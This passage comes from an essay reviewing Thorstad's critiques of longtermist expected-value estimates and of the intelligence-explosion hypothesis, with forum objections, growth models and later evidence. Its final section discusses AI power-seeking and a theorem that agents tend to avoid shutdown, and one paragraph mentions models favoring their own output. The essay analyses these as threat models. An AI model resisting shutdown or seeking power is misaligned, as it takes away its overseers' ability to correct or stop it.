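Thorstad then tries a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to settle the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the risk stays below about 1.34% per century. But settlers might stay on each planet for a thousand years, until it became crowded, before moving on to a star about five light-years away. Humanity would then spread 20 times more slowly and reach about 8,000 times fewer stars in the same time, because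 the number of stars within reach increases with the cube of the distance. For preventing extinction to still do more good, the risk would have to stay below 0.145% per century. The thousand years are a guess based on how people migrate on Earth, so this correction is supported by much less evidence than the one from falling fertility.

### Replies to the three corrections

Dan_Keys disputes the assumption behind the first correction, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes the third. In Mathers's thread, Greenblatt argued that very large populations are not extremely unlikely, because various people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. He also thinks average fertility should eventually rise again, because people who tend to have many children will make up a growing share of each generation unless someone actively suppresses this.

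Thorstad's paper already contains three answers to the selection argument. Fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, children only partly adopt their parents' attitudes to family size, and a small group would take many centuries to become a large share of humanity. The last answer has little force against people who think in millions of years. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every 50 years, the group would grow from 8 million to more than today's world population in about 500 years. The other two are better because they give reasons to doubt that any group would keep growing for that long. But the selection argument requires only one such group, and nobody can be confident that there will be none.

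Greenblatt's point is even stronger for digital minds. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates because it is uncertain whether they are possible or valuable, and because their numbers might change quite differently from ours. He adds that digital minds programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. So human fertility statistics give little reason to lower the estimates that count digital minds, which are the largest.

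Bentham's Bulldog largely accepts the corrections but denies that they matter. He answers the first two by repeating that there is some chance of reaching near-zero risk, and by adding that the future needn't be long to be valuable. A civilization in space that destroyed itself after 10,000 years might still create enormous value every year, perhaps by creating happy digital minds. He doubts that humanity will use the resources of space to create as many happy minds as possible, but if there is a 1% chance that it will, the population correction reduces the expected value of the future by only two orders of magnitude.

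He also works through an example. He starts with 10^30 future lives, gives that figure a 1% chance of being right, and takes off two orders of magnitude for each of Thorstad's two sets of objections. Preventing extinction still saves 10^24 lives in expectation, and a project that lowers the risk by one in a billion saves 10^15. The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the same discounts leave 10^10, and the same project saves ten people in expectation, so donors would have to ask what it costs.

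Bentham's Bulldog would reject the smaller figure, because he thinks there is some chance of vastly more than 10^52 people, or even of infinitely many. A commenter replied that if one action has infinite expected value, so does every other, because some chance of an infinite future remains whichever action someone takes. Bentham's Bulldog therefore can't use an infinite future to show that preventing extinction is better than buying malaria nets. To show that, he needs a finite number of future people and a reason to believe it.

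Another forum commenter objected to the word "mistakes" because Thorstad questions assumptions about risk and population rather than the moral mathematics itself. The objection is fair, but anyone who relies on an assumption that can change the answer by a factor of 2,000 should state it.

### When the long term decides

Even if preventing extinction is extremely valuable, long-run effects may determine the best choice in only a few decisions. *The scope of longtermism* examines how many, using a precise version of the view. Longtermism holds for a decision if the best option meets two conditions, judged by what people could reasonably expect beforehand. The option's long-run effects must be close to the best available, perhaps at least 90% as good. Its long-run benefits must also be greater than the short-run effects of any option, so that they "swamp" the short term. Thorstad gives three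 reasons why few decisions have such an option.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that most effects fade quickly. American bombs devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their prewar populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have found some effects that may have lasted, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that suffered most from the slave trade, but these are rare and often disputed. Thorstad concludes that large long-run effects are usually so improbable that they add little to an option's expected value. Trammell objects that a city could regain its old population and still be ten years behind where it would otherwise have been. This is a good objection to the figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a weaker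 one to the comparisons between heavily and lightly bombed areas.

Even when effects last, the good and bad ones may cancel out in expectation. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent. Nobody knows which is more likely, or whether the government would be good. Forecasts over 20 to 30 years have a mixed record, and outside a few narrow scientific fields, Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries.

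He borrows a formula for how much to trust an unreliable forecast. Someone who starts with no idea whether an act is good or bad should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + e²/s²), where e is the forecast's typical error and s is the typical size of effect they expected beforehand. If e is 100 times s, a forecast of a million lives saved should count as about 100. The formula assumes normal distributions, which make enormous effects almost impossible, and longtermists have no reason to accept that assumption.

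People may also be unaware of their best options. Treating 17 particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 can't identify those children and has to choose among half a dozen well-known charities. One swamping option is enough to make longtermism true of a decision, but a list of six charities is much less likely to include one than a list of everything physically possible.

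### Asteroids

Thorstad thinks none of these reasons has much force against asteroid detection. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, for $70 million. If the survey prevents extinction, the effect could last for a very long time. Scientists understand impacts well, and astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction. Congress also knew the survey was an option. Thorstad therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that longtermism was true of Congress's decision.

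Thorstad is much less willing to grant this for engineered pandemics or AI, where the evidence is thinner and efforts can backfire. For example, effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. They lost their seats on its board in 2023, and they may have funded the kind of system they feared.

Thorstad's figures support the case for asteroid detection less well than he thinks. He estimates that the survey cost $7 per life saved, assuming 10^13 future lives, one large impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one in a million chance that such an impact would cause extinction. But the $7 estimate doesn't account for how rare the impacts are. Including that raises the cost to about $42,000, several times the cost of saving a life through a good malaria charity. With 10^16 future lives, it falls to $42, far below the charity's cost. If instead ten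 billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20% per century, only 40 billion future lives are expected, and the cost is over $10 million.

### Trammell's objection

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* starts with Shivani, an imaginary philanthropist who has $10,000 and is willing to fund anything. Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermism is true of her choice. As Trammell explained in Mathers's thread, they argue that donating to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring, does more than twice as much good in the long run as donating to the top charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell does in the short run. If so, longtermism is also true of the choice facing anyone with a dollar to donate, because they too could fund asteroid monitoring. Most other projects may have effects that fade, cancel out or are unknown, but asteroid monitoring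 is an exception. Trammell concluded that longtermism is true of every decision about where to donate, and that Thorstad's paper contains no argument against this.

The forum user titotal answered that Thorstad had already called asteroid detection a special case and aimed his objections at causes such as AI. Trammell replied that this misses the point, because Thorstad's claim is about how many decisions longtermism covers, and asteroid detection is an option in every decision about where to give.

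Karthik Tadepalli then asked why, in that case, longtermists don't give all their money to asteroid monitoring. He suspected a "motte and bailey", in which people defend a modest claim under criticism and then go back to a bolder one. Trammell replied that most longtermists think other projects are even better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids to persuade people who doubt those projects. He added that he was defending neither AI work nor longtermism.

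Another user, David T, questioned the asteroid case, arguing that asteroid monitoring protects a much smaller future if AI may soon destroy humanity or make human astronomers irrelevant. David T added that monitoring may already have all the money it needs. Trammell accepted that these were reasonable objections to the claim that monitoring does twice as much good, but said that Thorstad doesn't make them in his paper.

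Trammell is right about the thesis as Thorstad defines it. A single suitable option brings a decision within longtermism's scope, so Thorstad's point that most options are unsuitable doesn't help him. Unawareness doesn't rule out asteroid monitoring for donors who have heard of it. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad accepted that longtermism may be true of philanthropists who are willing to fund any cause, but argued that it often fails within a single cause, for instance in a choice between two malaria programs. That claim is easier to defend, and Trammell's objection doesn't affect it. Many longtermists may also be able to accept it, since *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) describes the standard case for longtermism as covering only a small set of choices.

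But Trammell goes too far when he says that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted the paper in advance. Thorstad grants only that a new $70 million program was worth funding in the 1990s. That doesn't mean another dollar is as useful now that astronomers have found 95% of the large asteroids, though Thorstad doesn't make this point himself. He does note that other existential risks could greatly reduce the number of future lives at stake, which would weaken the whole case, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

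The objection also does little to justify what longtermists fund. They spend far more on AI than on asteroids, and an AI project needs its own evidence that it will do more good than harm. A donor who trusts the asteroid figures but not the forecasts about AI should fund asteroid monitoring until it can't use more money well, and then, if no other project passes the same test, go back to funding malaria nets.

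## The case against a rapid intelligence explosion

Longtermists who prioritize AI have often relied on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1966. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect machine intelligence to grow so fast for so long. He told Jacob Haimes of Into AI Safety that he chose this argument around 2021 because no other argument for extreme AI risk was then developed well enough for an academic reply. He said it was already losing popularity at the time.

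### What the hypothesis says

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people and control humanity's fate. Thorstad disputes the predicted growth, but accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

Growth can be fast without accelerating in the sense that most advocates of an intelligence explosion need. Something that doubles every two years grows by a larger amount each time, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. It takes 20 years to increase a thousandfold, while something growing at 2% a year takes almost 350. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, fast enough that the quantity becomes infinite at a fixed date. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a system's intelligence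 doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Advocates also set a very high threshold for an intelligence explosion. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Reaching these levels would require sustained rapid growth, but rapid growth often doesn't last. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

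### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the singularity hypothesis has a low prior probability, so its defenders must do more than show that explosive growth is possible or fits a few suggestive facts. The working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", which he later softened to "undersupported". The forum user RobertM, commenting on *Summary* (2024), Riley Harris's account of the paper, asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. Thorstad comes closest to an answer when he asks for measures of performance that rise exponentially.

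Research also tends to yield less as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that the productivity of that research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems get harder no matter who works on them.

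The chip figures are weaker evidence than they look. Over those 43 years, capacity grew about three-million-fold, while the research needed for each doubling grew only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling of capacity would have needed to increase research by only about 14% to keep growth steady. Any larger increase would have made growth accelerate.

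Bottlenecks are another obstacle to rapid self-improvement. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Self-improvement also depends on mines, chip factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. RobertM objected that the same reasoning would have predicted that AI could never become superhuman at chess. Another commenter, calebp, pointed out that developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use more computing power to generate it. Such substitutions make a complete halt in software progress less likely, but they don't speed up the construction of factories.

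Thorstad adds that rapid growth eventually runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Growth must therefore slow at some point, but not necessarily before machines far surpass people. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is far below the limit of what physics allows.

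His remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. If the relation is this weak, even exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

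This is the most important of the five, because it casts doubt on the link between better computers and more research. But the result depends on the unit of measurement. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Another possible measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI can finish. In 2023 the best models could finish tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by late 2026 they could often finish tasks that take a day or more.

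### What Chalmers and Bostrom assume

Chalmers argued in 2010 that people will build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, and that AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, will soon follow. AI+ would be better than people at designing AI, so it would build a more intelligent successor, which would do the same, until one system was as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. This requires that the gains not shrink from one generation to the next, so Chalmers proposes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If intelligence grows by 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations.

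Thorstad finds no support for the claim that the proportion would hold through so many generations. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't invent the computer.

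The earlier step to AI+ is also open to doubt. Chalmers thinks that if machine learning produces AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that progress on such algorithms had been neither quick nor easy. He wrote that deep learning had become good at recognizing speech, but that people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself. People no longer make all such improvements, but being good at a task is still different from being good at improving learning algorithms.

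Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise as the system contributes to its own design, and recalcitrance to stay low. Together, these would produce an intelligence explosion.

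Bostrom gives several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to improve. Engineers could simplify a computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason why they would add up to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, or that progress might take off once a system's general reasoning is good enough to work on itself. Thorstad replies that this merely restates the singularity hypothesis.

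Bostrom's hyperbolic growth requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, the assumption Thorstad finds least supported. Bostrom's figure of 18 months follows from this assumption if human effort stays constant while the system's effort starts out equal to it and grows with the system's intelligence. With the same starting speed but constant recalcitrance, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take about 13 years. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, it would take more than 2,000 years.

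Bostrom bases the assumption on history, supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that recalcitrance has been increasing, because the effort needed to double chip capacity has risen 18-fold and intelligence hasn't doubled along with hardware. He is wrong about the hardware, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of capacity, not per doubling. Capacity grew by a factor of three million, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000, which is close to the pattern Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's point about intelligence is much stronger, since computing power becoming easier to add doesn't show that intelligence has become easier to add.

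### How growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns

Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made the main objection within hours of Harris's summary. A 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then his colleagues, had already shown that growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas become much harder to find. They considered an economy that can turn its output into more AI workers. Doubling its machines and workers doubles its output even without new ideas, so a small stream of new ideas is enough to make growth speed up.

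In a simpler model, capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^k, starting at a pace that would double it in a year.

| k | What happens to percentage growth | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls quickly | 88 years | 2,900 years |
| 0.9 | Falls slowly | 14 years | 43 years |
| 1 | Stays constant | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | Rises slowly | 7 years | 11 years |
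| 1.5 | Rises quickly | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |

Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if k is above 1. Diminishing returns lower k, but not necessarily below 1. If research effort grows as A^s, and each doubling becomes harder in proportion to A^b, then k = 1 + s − b. Ideas get harder to find whenever b is above zero, but percentage growth slows only if b is larger than s. For chips, b was about 0.2. In the table, a k of 0.9 still gives a thousandfold increase in 14 years, so the threshold matters less than both sides tend to suggest.

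Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, because anyone can get around them by strengthening their growth assumptions. He counts them as one of five reasons for doubt that together put the burden of proof on the hypothesis. That is a fair description of his paper. But the growth models get acceleration from the specific claims that AI can replace human workers and that more output buys more AI, not from arbitrarily strengthening an assumption, and people can look for evidence on both claims.

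The rest of the exchange was partly about terminology. Thorstad said he had written about a technological singularity, not an economic one, which most economists doubt. Matthew Barnett answered that economists regard technology as the main source of long-run growth, so the two are hard to separate. Sevilla had mentioned growth of 10% a year in China, and Thorstad rightly said steady 10% growth is exponential, not accelerating. He was less convincing when he called it "deeply misleading" to say that growth has accelerated through most of history. As Ryan Greenblatt replied, growth rates today are far higher than for most of the past, even if the change was slow.

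Harris defended Thorstad better by arguing that an economy growing ten times faster wouldn't show that AI could overpower humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who would call it a "singularity" if the economy grew tenfold within a decade, agreed that people might remain in control throughout.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have since tried to test the growth assumptions directly in a draft called *Rebooting the singularity*. They use a measure called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If research effort grows in step with software efficiency, growth accelerates whenever r is above 1. A forum reader who checked their figures found an estimate of 1.51 for linear programming, a standard optimization method, where the source seemed to give 1.077. Kirk-Giannini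 agreed that the draft needed correcting but preferred estimates made by a simpler method. The draft had also misprinted a 90% interval, which should run from 0.82 to 2.42, a range compatible with either accelerating or slowing growth.

The same reader doubted that doubling computing power would double research output, because copies of one AI share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. Her copies could work on different problems and learn different skills, while a laboratory that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

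How much research the copies must do for growth to accelerate depends on r. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient, so that a laboratory can run ten times as many AI researchers. If r is 1.077, growth accelerates only if together they do at least 8.5 times as much research as before; if r is 2.42, 2.6 times is enough. Nobody has measured r or the increase in research well enough to settle whether growth would accelerate.

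AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so machines that help build better machines are much less speculative than when Thorstad's paper came out. But the laboratories have also been buying far more chips, and rising inputs can produce fast progress without any feedback, as they did for decades under Moore's law. Progress that kept speeding up while human effort and computing power stayed the same would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

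The need for human judgment may also remain a bottleneck for now. Language models can favor their own output over better work by people, and a system that does this would be bad at judging which changes to itself to keep. But Thorstad's argument depends on some such bottleneck lasting, and a weakness in current models doesn't show that one will.

Thorstad declined to predict where AI is heading when Haimes asked him in October 2025. He warned that skeptics have damaged their credibility by saying AI would never do something that it did six months later. He was also disappointed by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff published that year, because he thought its authors were capable of much better research. By the start of 2026, he was examining the scenario's timelines in detail on his blog.

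### If growth is fast but not explosive

Some philosophers now defend a more modest claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are very unlikely, but maintains that self-improvement could quickly change AI models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini similarly distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and consider the weak version nearly as worrying and much easier to defend.

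Thorstad told Haimes that this is "an entirely different claim" and that people use the word "weak" to back away from what they once said. History supports him, since a 2012 anthology on the subject had already made accelerating growth part of the definition. He also granted that some models support the stronger claim, though he sees them less often than attempts to redefine it. But donors need to know whether AI is dangerous, and they can't learn that from a dispute about definitions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for AI research that speeds itself up, but assumes that capability won't make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Most of Thorstad's objections don't undermine safety work of that kind.

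Thorstad explains in his paper what becomes harder to show without an explosion. If AI improves gradually, other projects can compete and people have time to react, so one system is less likely to gain control of the world. Defenders must also explain how a less powerful system could destroy humanity or permanently end its prospects, which is much more than causing a financial crash or misfiring some weapons. The hope that AI will end the time of perils faces a similar difficulty because it also depends on extraordinarily powerful AI. Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, today's safety research may be useless by the time the danger arrives, and later generations will be better placed to act. That point has lost much of its force now that AI is doing research at the laboratories that build it.

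Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the singularity hypothesis and the other main argument for catastrophe, that AI will seek power. In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad asks for proof that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree and not merely find it useful. He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes favor keeping options open, and so favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose to go there. If that seems too easy, he argues, then counting arrangements of rewards is a poor way to predict behavior, because training doesn't pick an agent's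 values at random. This is a good objection to the theorem, though it doesn't show that training will produce safe values. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but suspects that the idea may not help much in predicting what agents will do, since one can't always say which of their options gives them more power. Thorstad planned a blog series on power-seeking theorems for 2025, but it does not seem to have appeared.
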